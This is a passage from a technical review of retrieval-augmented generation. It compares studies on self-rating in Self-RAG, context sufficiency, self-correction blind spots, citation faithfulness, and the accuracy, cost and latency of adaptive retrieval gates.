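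Self-RAG rates relevance and support, but not sufficiency or truth.

### How well do Self-RAG's ratings match people's?

Most published checks of Self-RAG's ratings compare one model's ratings with another's. For example, the critic model that labelled Self-RAG's training data matched GPT-4 on 80.2 percent of relevance labels.

That is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because Asai and colleagues trained the critic to imitate GPT-4, mistakes included. If GPT-4 tended to accept any passage with the right surname in it, a critic that did the same would score perfectly. Asai and colleagues checked 20 of GPT-4's relevance labels themselves and agreed with 19, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 76 to 99 percent. Even if the true rate is exactly 95 percent, the critic's agreement with people on relevance could be anywhere from 75 to 85 percent, depending on how often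 its disagreements with GPT-4 corrected errors rather than adding new ones.

Judging support also seems to need a stronger model than judging relevance does. A critic built on FLAN-3B, a smaller model, scored 82.0 percent on relevance, slightly better than the Llama 2 critic, but only 73.1 percent on support, where the Llama 2 critic scored 93.5 percent.

In the most important check, human annotators reviewed 50 of the finished system's outputs from PopQA and the biography test. They judged whether each answer was plausible and supported by its passage, and whether the model had rated relevance and support correctly. They mostly agreed with the model's ratings.

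When Asai and colleagues scored whether Self-RAG's answers were plausible and supported, they left out every output that the model itself had marked as irrelevant or unsupported. The score therefore measures how often the model is right when it approves an answer, but not how often it rejects a good one. Suppose the model approves 70 of 100 answers and people find that 63 of those are supported. The score is 90 percent whether the other 30 answers are all bad or all good. The score also doesn't measure the share of all Self-RAG's answers that are supported, which is what a user would want to know.

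In one annotated example, Self-RAG was asked who wrote *The Lie*. It retrieved a passage about *Lying*, an essay by Sam Harris, and named Harris as the author. It rated the passage as relevant and the answer as fully supported, but the annotators judged both ratings wrong. The same model makes both ratings, so if it confuses two books when rating relevance, it is likely to confuse them again when rating support.

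Self-RAG's support ratings can be correct even when its answer is only partially supported, because some sentences may go unrated. In a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, it correctly rated the first sentence as fully supported by the passage it was using. It then wrote that he was born in Moscow and is president of the Russian Guild of Film Producers, neither of which the passage mentions. The sentences making these claims have no support ratings in the published output, because Self-RAG was still using the passage from the first sentence. The annotators marked the ratings as correct but the biography as only partially supported.

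### Is there enough in the passages to answer?

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved text sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. Contradictory or inconclusive text is insufficient. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so the mistaken profile of Tapner would count as sufficient. Joren and colleagues chose this definition partly because a system in use has no reference answer to compare with.

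Joren and colleagues tested automatic raters against human labels for 115 pairs of questions and retrieved texts. People had judged whether each text was sufficient to answer its question, without seeing the reference answer. The pairs were deliberately hard, and many of the insufficient texts contained a name from the question.

| Rater | Needs the reference answer? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example | no | 93.0% |
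| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | no | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions only | no | 87.0% |
| TRUE-NLI, which tests whether the text implies the reference answer | yes | 82.6% |
| A search for the reference answer in the text | yes | 80.9% |

Gemini's 93 percent figure measures agreement with people, so it is better evidence than the critic's agreement with GPT-4. However, the sample is small, and Gemini's lead over a plain text search is only 14 pairs.

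Joren and colleagues used the Gemini rater to sort questions from three test sets by whether the text was sufficient to answer them, and then looked at how several models answered. On MuSiQue, the text was insufficient for 55.4 percent of questions. When the text was insufficient, the strongest models still answered correctly 35 to 62 percent of the time, but every model often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Even with sufficient text, wrong answers were usually more common than refusals.

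The models also declined to answer less often with retrieval. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval and 18.6 percent of them with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1 to 52 percent, and GPT-4o's from 34.4 to 31.2 percent. Some of this drop is intended, since a model that has found the answer should give it. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

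Refusing whenever the text is insufficient would discard all the correct answers that models give in those cases. Some of those answers come from memory, some are lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and others combine a fact in the text with one the model already knows.

Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label, supplied by FLAMe, with the model's confidence in its own answer. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model judge several times whether they were correct. For commercial models, they asked for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. A logistic regression then used both signals to estimate the probability of a wrong answer, and the system declined to answer if that probability was too high.

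They compared this with using the model's confidence alone, at the same coverage (the share of questions the system answers). On HotpotQA, when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70 percent of the questions, the sufficiency label raised its accuracy by more than 5 points, or about 18 more right answers out of 350. Gemma 27B, an open model, gained more than 10 points where its accuracy was highest, but this was at low coverage, so the gain is measured on fewer questions. On MuSiQue, Gemma gained nothing. It answered only 18.4 percent of those questions correctly overall, and the sufficiency label had a weight of zero in the fitted regression.

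Adding a separate rater's judgment can therefore work better than relying on the model's confidence alone, at least when the model is reasonably good at the task. Joren and colleagues did not test the rater's sufficiency label by itself, so we can't tell whether it is better than the model's confidence.

### A second look with and without new evidence

A model can also reread its answer and try to correct it without outside help. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), experiments in 2023 found that this often failed to improve answers to reasoning problems. More recent results are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains both with and without access to outside sources, but the gains were steadier with access. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small models, beyond a certain point longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy.

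When a model misses its own mistake, it may lack the knowledge to see it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message states that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the same statement appears as the beginning of the model's own answer. The measure is:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

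A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than the user's. If the rate falls from 80 percent to 40 percent, the blind spot is 50 percent. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent. Among commercial models, it was 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, both since superseded.

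These models evidently had the knowledge to correct their errors, because adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. Tsui traces the problem to training data. A typical example in the usual fine-tuning sets contains no words that mark a change of mind, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large sets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 to 170 such words. Reasoning models should therefore be better at catching their own errors.

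*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that even models without reasoning training can recover from errors inserted into their reasoning. This is compatible with Tsui's finding, because a model with a blind spot of 64.5 percent still recovers from its own errors about a third as often as from the user's.

Planted errors make self-correction look easier than it is, because models can recognise most of them. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of these. Some of the rest may have been too subtle to notice, but many were probably beyond the model's knowledge, so rereading would not fix them.

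The best argument for checking an answer against retrieved text is that the model doesn't have to rely only on the parameters that produced the answer. When GPT-3 wrongly named Sachin Kundalkar as the director of *The White Suit*, rechecking from memory would have drawn on those same parameters. Given the passage about Lazar Ristovski, the checker only has to notice that two names differ, which requires no knowledge of film. But a passage about the wrong person would make the check worse than useless, as the one about Noel Black did for GPT-3's original answer.

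Tsui's results also suggest that the way a system presents text affects how many errors the checker catches. Self-RAG rates each sentence in the middle of its own output, which is where Tsui's models missed the most errors. Self-RAG's training on ratings may well overcome this. For a model without that training, it would be easy to copy the draft and the passage into a new request and ask whether the passage supports the draft, as if someone else had written it.

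### Did the cited passage influence the answer?

A model can cite a passage that fully supports its answer without having used the passage to produce that answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then cite any document that mentions Berlin. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and helped cause the model to write it.

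A reader can still use an unfaithful citation to verify a statement, so the harm is limited, but it is greatest when documents change. If a model has been answering questions about a company's policy from memory, its answer will stay the same after the company updates the policy, and readers could not have predicted this from the earlier citations.

An answer's text looks the same whether or not the model used the document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) concludes that researchers must examine the model's internal computation to tell which happened. Other researchers alter the passages and check whether the answer changes.

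Wallat and colleagues took a short phrase from an answer by Command R+, a model built for RAG, added it to the end of another passage and asked the question again. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when the passage was random, and in 57 percent when the model had identified it as relevant but hadn't cited it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B with a control in which they added no text. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead, although the Ledger article was still there.

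This happened for 14.0 percent of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8 percent on HAGRID, 9.1 percent on QAMPARI and 2.9 percent on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan report about one unfaithful citation in seven on the first three sets, which are based on Wikipedia, but that rate fits only Natural Questions and HAGRID. Across all three, the rate is closer to one in eight.

The control mattered for passages that the model had already cited for something else. With the phrase in place, the model cited 79 to 90 percent of these passages somewhere in its answer, but it cited all of them without the phrase, so the phrase did not raise the citation rate.

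The test also can't show that the original citation was unfaithful, because the model may have taken the answer from the Ledger article the first time and then been careless about which passage to cite the second time. Khan and Bhuyan point out that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, since the words are in it. The test does establish that a few matching words are sometimes enough to make the model cite a passage.

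Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, including Search-R1. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one, R-Search, was 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. The agents' rewards depended on the final answer and, for R-Search, on the search steps, so a misplaced citation didn't lower the reward. But in these tests the agents were given five fixed passages and couldn't search, so they may behave differently in normal use.

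### Changing the facts in the passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran a more direct test on questions from ASQA. They found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gives the false value must have taken it from the passages, while one that repeats the original is answering from memory.

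| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models cited a passage for nearly all the answers they gave from memory, about as often as for answers they took from the passages. A citation is therefore no evidence that the model used its sources.

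The percentages depend on the details of the test. Abbas and colleagues normally moved dates by 18 to 40 years. With a shift of 2 to 5 years, the rate for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 8.2 to 4.6 percent, and with a shift of 120 to 200 years it rose to 16.3 percent. The rates therefore partly measure how often a model rejects an implausible passage, which is often good judgement. In an earlier version of the test, they forgot to change dates in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the rates.

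The largest Qwen model often gave both the passage's date and the date from its memory, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. This is better than giving either date alone, but the table counts these 140 cases as answers from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3 to 20.0 percent.

### The model's own signals against a separate verifier

Abbas and colleagues then compared ten ways of detecting memory answers on the same claims. One was a separate verifier, a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another. It did no better than chance for any of the six models, and neither did three similar verifiers. The best methods compared the answering model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the passages, and their average AUC was 0.79, where 0.5 is chance.

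They argue that the verifier failed because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with it, so a check for support is bound to pass. That is a good reason to expect failure in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because they had removed the original date from every passage. No passage cited for a memory answer could contain that answer's date. When Qwen2.5 7B took its answer from the passages, 96.5 percent of the cited passages did contain the date. Searching the cited passage for the date would therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly, yet the verifier gave the memory answers a higher average support score (0.329 compared with 0.214). It failed to detect that a passage contradicted a sentence, which a stronger verifier might be able to do.

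Unlike Self-RAG's self-critique, the probability comparison is computed by a program, and the model never states a judgement. The comparison mostly reflects what the model knew before it saw the passages, but a model can know a date and still take it from the text. Abbas and colleagues consider it too inaccurate to act on, largely because answers from memory are uncommon. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, answers from memory 8.2 percent of the time. If a detector flagged 70 percent of those answers and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the others, about five in six flagged answers would have come from the passages.

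## Are the accuracy gains worth their cost?

Papers on adaptive retrieval usually compare a new method with a system that reads a generous fixed number of passages, often five, for every question. Beating that system proves little, because always reading fewer passages might work just as well. On Natural Questions, Dong and colleagues measured 65.5 percent accuracy when a system always read three passages and 65.9 percent when it always read five. Suppose an adaptive method also scored 65.5 percent while reading three passages on average. It would read 40 percent less than the five-passage system with almost no loss of accuracy, but so would the system that always reads three, so the method's decisions would have contributed nothing.

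Another simple alternative is to choose at random which questions get a passage. For example, a system can average half a passage per question by reading one passage for half of the questions and none for the rest. Its expected accuracy is midway between its accuracy with no passage and its accuracy with one. An adaptive method that reads the same amount is useful only if it chooses those questions better than random selection does.

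### Seven settings with the same budget

Dong and colleagues built their experiments around this budget-matched comparison. Their adaptive system first has the model answer closed-book and keeps the answer if its average log probability is above a threshold. Otherwise the model reads one or five passages and answers again. The simple policy is the best fixed number of passages, or random mix of numbers, under the same cap on average passages per question. They chose both policies on four fifths of the questions, scored them on the remaining fifth, and averaged the results over 20 splits of the data.

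The experiments used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning turned off, and about 2,000 questions in each of seven settings. In the three "pool" settings, each question comes with its own small set of candidate passages, which usually contains the answer. In the other four, the retriever searches an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, which is much harder. MS MARCO consists of questions that people typed into a search engine. All figures are percentages, and the rescue and harm rates are for five passages.

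| Setting | No passages | One | Three | Five | Rescue | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, pool, 8B | 54.1 | 77.7 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 33.7 | 3.7 |
| Natural Questions, pool, 8B | 23.7 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 44.3 | 2.1 |
| MS MARCO, pool, 8B | 14.7 | 30.4 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 18.9 | 2.8 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia, 8B | 54.1 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia, 8B | 23.7 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 8.4 |
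| TriviaQA, Wikipedia, 32B | 68.2 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 61.6 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia, 32B | 34.8 | 29.0 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 12.3 | 12.5 |

The same model on the same TriviaQA questions gains 30 points of accuracy from five passages from the pools, but 1.4 points from five Wikipedia passages. Retrieval almost never spoils an answer when the passages come from the pools, but it spoils between 8 and 16 percent of answers when they come from Wikipedia.

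The next table shows how many points the adaptive policy gained over the best simple policy at three caps.

| Setting | Half a passage | Two passages | Three passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, pool, 8B | +7.5 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| Natural Questions, pool, 8B | +5.4 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| MS MARCO, pool, 8B | +2.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia, 8B | +3.7 | +5.1 | +4.8 |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia, 8B | +2.9 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
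| TriviaQA, Wikipedia, 32B | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia, 32B | +1.2 | +3.5 | +3.9 |

At a cap of half a passage per question, the adaptive policy was more accurate in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. Some questions get no passage at that cap, and choosing them by the model's confidence works better than choosing at random. At caps of one passage or more, the gain nearly vanished with the pools. When the simple policy could also read two or three passages for every question, the adaptive policy lost by 1.3 points on TriviaQA at a cap of two and by 2.1 on Natural Questions at a cap of three.

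At the higher caps, substantial gains remained in only two settings, both with Wikipedia, and one of those gains is doubtful. For the 32B model on Natural Questions, the gain at a cap of two was 3.5 points under the main scoring rule but only 0.6 under exact match and 0.4 under F1. The main rule accepts any answer that contains the reference, and this model writes longer answers when it reads passages, which may have inflated its score. The adaptive policy also read 1.93 passages per question in that setting, while the simple one read 0.79. The 8B model's gain on TriviaQA is much better supported, at 5.3 points under exact match and 4.9 under F1.

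### Whether to read and how much to read

A gate beats a random mixture only if the questions it selects benefit more from retrieval than the average question does. For a gate that chooses between two depths, Dong and colleagues state this as an identity:

accuracy of gate − accuracy of mixture = Cov(selected, benefit)

"Selected" is 1 if the gate gives the question the larger number of passages and 0 otherwise. "Benefit" is +1 if the extra passages make a wrong answer right, −1 if they make a right answer wrong and 0 otherwise.

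In the TriviaQA pools, giving the model one passage raises accuracy by 23.6 points on average, so doing this for a random half of the questions would add 11.8 points. The gate also gave the passage to half of the questions, but it raised accuracy by about 19.3 points. The questions it selected must therefore have gained about 38.6 points on average, while the rest would have gained only about 8.6.

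A model's closed-book confidence, measured before it reads any passages, helps predict whether reading one passage will correct its answer or spoil it, but is little help in predicting the effect of going from one passage to five. Dong and colleagues took the questions on which extra reading changed whether the answer was right, and measured how well low confidence separated the corrected answers from the spoiled ones. The AUC was between 0.63 and 0.74 for the first passage, but between 0.44 and 0.58, which is close to chance, for the step from one to five. This is unsurprising, because closed-book confidence contains no information about the passages. Policies that could choose among zero, one and five passages did no better than those with only two options.

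The retriever's similarity scores were sometimes more useful. In the Natural Questions and MS MARCO pools, they predicted the benefit of reading more with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.61. In all four Wikipedia settings, they also predicted the benefit of the first passage about as well as the model's confidence did, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.76. These scores exist only after a search, so a system can't use them to avoid searching, but a search took just 18 milliseconds in these experiments. It would be worth testing a system that searches every time and uses the scores to decide whether the model should read the result, with no closed-book draft.

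### How much a perfect gate could gain

Suppose a gate always knew whether five passages would help. It would keep every answer that the model gets right from memory and add every rescue. For the 32B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, it would score

68.2 + 9.2 = 77.4 percent

The other fixed policy, always reading five passages, scores 61.6 percent, and avoiding all the harm adds 15.8 points, which again gives 77.4 percent. In general, a perfect choice between the two policies beats the better one by the smaller of the rescue rate and the harm rate.

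The real gate scored about 69.2 percent, 1.0 point higher than never retrieving. That is roughly a ninth of the 9.2 points available. With a cap of two passages, it skipped retrieval for 86 percent of questions and read 0.53 passages on average.

Comparing this gate only with always reading five passages would overstate its benefit. The gate scores about 7.6 points higher and reads 89 percent fewer passages, but turning the retriever off gains 6.6 of those points without reading any passages.

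The rule about the smaller rate also applies to the pools, where five passages harm only 2.1 to 3.7 percent of answers. No gate choosing between zero and five passages could therefore gain more than that over always reading five. This limit doesn't apply when the budget is too small to retrieve for every question, because a gate can then also gain by giving passages to the questions they would help. At half a passage per question, a perfect allocation would have gained 10.5 to 23.6 points, and the actual allocation captured 8 to 35 percent of that gain.

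For the 8B model on Natural Questions with Wikipedia, a perfect allocation at two passages would have added 14.3 points, but the actual gate added only 0.6. Retrieval helps that model on average, so accuracy drops whenever the gate wrongly skips it, and the confidence signal wasn't good enough to make up for those mistakes.

### When a gate saves time

To measure its confidence, the model has to write a closed-book answer to every question, including those it will answer again with passages. Let *p* be the time this draft takes, *c* the time to search, read the passages and answer, and *s* the share of questions for which the gate skips retrieval. The average times are:

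always retrieving: c

gate: p + (1 − s) × c

The gate is faster if *p* + (1 − *s*) × *c* < *c*, which simplifies to *s* > *p*/*c*. This assumes that, with passages, the skipped questions would have taken about as long to answer as the others.

Dong and colleagues timed both models on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, handling one question at a time. The table gives average times in milliseconds and the share of questions for which a gate must skip retrieval to be faster than always reading one or five passages. The last column shows how many points the adaptive policy, with a cap of two passages, gains over simple policies that take the same time on average.

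| Setting | Draft | One passage | Five passages | Must skip (one) | Must skip (five) | Gain at equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, pool, 8B | 107 | 146 | 276 | 73% | 39% | −3.0 |
| Natural Questions, pool, 8B | 141 | 166 | 259 | 85% | 55% | −3.3 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia, 8B | 107 | 132 | 201 | 81% | 53% | +4.4 |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia, 8B | 141 | 166 | 240 | 85% | 59% | −2.7 |
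| TriviaQA, Wikipedia, 32B | 394 | 502 | 795 | 79% | 50% | +1.0 |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia, 32B | 645 | 671 | 1,037 | 96% | 62% | +3.2 |

The draft takes nearly as long as an answer with one passage because most of the time goes into writing. The 8B model takes about 27 milliseconds to write each token, while reading an extra passage adds little time. The gate kept its advantage in the three settings where it skipped at least 60 percent of questions. It skipped only 19 percent on the TriviaQA pools and skipped none on the Natural Questions pools.

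Even the clear gains at an average of half a passage per question mostly disappear once drafting time is included. On the Natural Questions pools, a gate that retrieves one passage for half the questions takes about 141 + 0.5 × 166 = 224 milliseconds per question and scores about 48 percent. In the same time, a system without a gate could read five passages for 62 percent of questions and one for the rest, and score about 64 percent.

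These timings apply to short answers, where the draft becomes the final answer if the gate skips retrieval. TARG scores only the first 20 tokens of a draft, so the model still has to write a long answer whether or not it retrieves. Skipping retrieval therefore saves only the search and the extra reading, about 94 milliseconds for the 8B model with five Wikipedia passages. When the gate calls for retrieval, the system throws away a draft that took about 20 × 27 = 540 milliseconds to write. On this rough estimate, the gate would have to skip retrieval for 85 percent of questions to save time. The break-even point would be lower on a server that handles many requests together or reuses part of the draft's computation.

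Whether the gains are worth their cost can depend on whether cost is measured in money or time, because providers of commercial models also charge for the text the models read. At the prices Mallen and colleagues paid for GPT-3, a closed-book answer cost about 15 percent as much as one with a passage, so a gate would save money if it skipped retrieval for more than 15 percent of questions. *AB-RAG* (2026) keeps retrieving until the model is confident or reaches a fixed limit, which also caps the cost of each question on a paid service. Its policy offered no benefit for one small model.

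### Running times of the main methods

Three studies compare the speed and scores of more elaborate methods with those of one-pass retrieval. Yan and colleagues timed corrective RAG and Self-RAG on PopQA and scored them by accuracy. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) timed FLARE and DRAGIN with Llama 3 8B on 2WikiMultihopQA and scored them by F1. Zheng and Worring (2026), in *LatentRAG*, timed search agents built on Qwen2.5 7B and scored them by exact match, averaging over seven test sets. The studies used different hardware and software, so only times from the same study are comparable.

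| Comparison | Method | Seconds per question | Relative to one-pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | One-pass | 0.363 | 1.0 | 52.8 |
| | Corrective RAG | 0.512 | 1.4 | 59.8 |
| | Self-RAG | 0.741 | 2.0 | 54.9 |
| | Both combined | 0.908 | 2.5 | 61.8 |
| *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* | One-pass | 3.03 | 1.0 | 33.7 |
| | FLARE | 10.14 | 3.3 | 34.9 |
| | DRAGIN | 14.60 | 4.8 | 35.4 |
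| Zheng and Worring | One-pass | 0.359 | 1.0 | 25.7 |
| | Search-o1 | 4.937 | 13.8 | 27.5 |
| | Search-R1 | 5.372 | 15.0 | 42.5 |

On these figures, corrective RAG takes about 2 seconds of extra computation for each additional right answer, and Self-RAG about 18. But Yan and colleagues call the times a rough estimate of the generation phase and leave out retrieval and data processing. For corrective RAG, the times therefore exclude the web search, page downloads and probably the ChatGPT call that writes the keywords. In Yalavarthi's reproduction, the grader rejected the passages or rated them uncertain for 46 percent of PopQA questions, so a complete system would search the web for nearly half of them. It must therefore take well over 1.4 times as long as one-pass retrieval.

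FLARE and DRAGIN take three to five times as long as one-pass retrieval for a gain of one or two points. On ComplexWebQuestions, another set of multi-step questions, FLARE took four times as long and DRAGIN nearly six, and both scored more than four points lower. Simple uncertainty estimates require far less computation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that they needed at most two model calls per question.

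Search-R1 is the slowest method in the table, taking 5 seconds longer than one-pass retrieval, but it also improves accuracy by far the most, at 16.8 points. Some of that gain comes from its training on similar questions, which the one-pass model didn't have. Search-o1 takes almost as long and gains 1.8 points, so the time an agent takes doesn't predict how much it improves accuracy.

Zheng and Worring found that, on questions that need several facts, Search-R1 spent about 90 percent of its time writing out thoughts and queries rather than searching. Their own system, LatentRAG, avoids most of that writing by processing a fixed set of placeholder tokens in one step and sending the resulting vectors to the retriever in place of a written query. Trained on examples from Search-R1, it scored 43.5 percent in 0.593 seconds, only 1.7 times as long as one-pass retrieval. However, nobody can read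 its reasoning or queries unless the system translates them back into words, which raises the time to 1.97 seconds. If the approach holds up outside these tests, the long delays of search agents may be temporary.

### Building and maintaining the system

Running time leaves out the work of building the system, and of rebuilding parts of it when a better model comes out.

| Method | To build it | To change the main model |
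|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty threshold | Collect several hundred questions with known answers | Choose the threshold again |
| Adaptive-RAG | Run three routes on labelled questions and train a classifier | Label the questions again, since the new model knows different facts |
| Corrective RAG | Train a grader, set two thresholds and connect a web search | Keep the same grader |
| Self-RAG | Collect labels from GPT-4, train a critic, then train the main model | Train the new model on the same data |
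| Trained search agent | Train the model by reinforcement learning with a search tool | Train the new model |

Self-RAG needed about 47,000 labels from GPT-4 before its training could begin. An uncertainty threshold needs far less data, but tuning it on too few questions gives unreliable results. When Dong and colleagues used 120 questions, the accuracy they measured during tuning was 2.6 points too high for the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia. With 960 questions, the error fell to 0.5 points. A badly tuned threshold can also be worse than none. On the Natural Questions pools, a threshold tuned on 60 questions did 1.8 points worse than the best simple policy.

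### Do newer models still need adaptive retrieval?

If newer models can ignore irrelevant passages on their own, varying the number of passages may no longer be worthwhile. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Necessity of Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* with a filter that reads ten retrieved passages and lists any helpful ones. One version of the filter uses GPT-4, and the other is a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on 100,000 queries labelled by GPT-3.5 and then on 5,000 labelled by GPT-4. The system always searches, so the experiment tests how much the model should read.

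They compared both filters with fixed depths of zero to ten passages, taken either in the retriever's order or after GPT-4 re-ranked them. Each score is an average across ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists. "Best fixed" is the fixed depth that scored highest for that model.

| Model that answers | Always ten | Best fixed | Trained filter | GPT-4 filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
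| Alpaca 7B | 18.0 | 20.9 | 20.2 | 20.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0 | 26.1 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 35.3 | 35.3 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 30.1 | 29.7 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 34.2 | 34.4 | 32.8 | 33.4 |

In Feng and colleagues' table, the best fixed depth beats both filters in five of the eight rows, including both for Qwen3, which contradicts their claim that their method achieves the best performance in most scenarios. The best fixed depth is known only in hindsight, but always reading ten passages requires no such knowledge, and filtering made almost no difference to average quality compared with that approach. Over the eight rows, always reading ten passages averages 29.8, compared with 29.5 for the trained filter and 29.9 for the GPT-4 filter.

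They conclude that adaptive retrieval protects weak models from irrelevant text and saves strong models from reading it. Alpaca's results support the first claim, since ten passages lowered its score and filtering restored it. GPT-4o's results fit the conclusion less well, because it is one of the strongest models in the test but still gained accuracy from the filter. The saving is also uncertain. They report no running times, and a 7-billion-parameter filter may take about as long to read all ten passages as an 8-billion-parameter model would. The filter makes more sense in front of a much larger or more expensive model.

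Such a filter can discard passages that don't help to answer the question, but it has no information about whether the model already knows the answer. The ELI5 results point to this limitation, since in five of the eight rows the model scored higher with no passages than with any fixed depth or filter. GPT-4o scored 27.3 from memory and 22.7 with the GPT-4 filter.

### A case where the number of results matters

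Adaptation has more favourable results on database questions. A model that writes database queries needs three tables, for films, directors and awards, to answer "List all movies directed by Spielberg that won an Oscar", while other questions need only one. *Retrieve Only Relevant Tables Whether Few or Many* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small encoder that reads the question together with the candidate tables and scores each table. The encoder also scores an extra threshold token, which sets a different cut-off for each question, and the system keeps every table that scores higher than the token.

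With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B writing the queries, the method gave the right result for 71.5 percent of questions on Spider, a standard test of this task. Always retrieving three tables with Contriever used about as many tokens but got 66.3 percent right. On BIRD, a harder test, the method got 53.3 percent right, compared with 49.8 percent for always retrieving five tables with Contriever.

Part of that lead comes from better ranking, because Kim and colleagues trained their encoder on these datasets, while Contriever is a general-purpose retriever. The lead over JAR, a re-ranking method designed for tables, is smaller at the same fixed depths: 2.7 points on Spider and 1.3 on BIRD. A cleaner test would cut off the encoder's own ranking at a fixed number of tables.

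The method was also faster than adaptive methods designed for text. On Spider it took 2.2 seconds per question, compared with 4.0 for FLARE and 6.3 for Adaptive-RAG, and its accuracy was more than 8 points higher than that of either. It avoids the computation needed for a draft because a small encoder chooses the tables before the large model writes anything. It also bases how much to retrieve on what the retriever found, which may be why it works for this decision when the closed-book confidence that Dong and colleagues tested did not.

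The advantage should be largest where questions differ most in how much information they require. Questions in Spider 2.0, a test built from company databases, require anywhere from 1 to 366 tables. The method improved results on this test, but the task was too hard for the improvement to mean much. Accuracy with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was at most 5.7 percent, and it was only 7.4 percent even when the model was given exactly the right tables.

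### When adaptation pays

For short factual questions, a confidence gate is worth considering if retrieval corrects many answers and spoils many others, as it did for the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia. If the retriever rarely does harm, reading two or three passages for every question is simpler and at least as accurate. If it does harm and seldom helps, switching it off or replacing it is better. A gate is also worthwhile when the budget allows less than one passage per question, if the limit is on money or tokens. If the limit is on time, the gate is worthwhile only if it skips more than *p*/*c* of the questions.

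For questions that need several facts, a trained agent's accuracy gain over a single search can justify the extra searches if users will wait five seconds instead of a fraction of a second. That may well be true for research questions, but it probably isn't for a customer-service chat that mostly looks up single facts.

A developer can measure most of this before building anything, by running the model with and without passages on a sample of real questions with known answers. Dong and colleagues simulated such pilots with 400 questions each, using a cautious rule that chose the fastest policy reliably within one point of the best fixed depth's accuracy. On the TriviaQA and Natural Questions pools, the rule made the same choice as it would have with all the data at least 98 percent of the time. For the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, where the gate had its clearest success, the choices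 matched only 34 percent of the time, because several policies were nearly tied. In 10 percent of those pilots, the chosen policy was more than a point less accurate than the best fixed depth. A less cautious version of the rule made that mistake 56 percent of the time, so a developer who gets a close result needs a larger sample before building the gate.

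## When do these methods fail?

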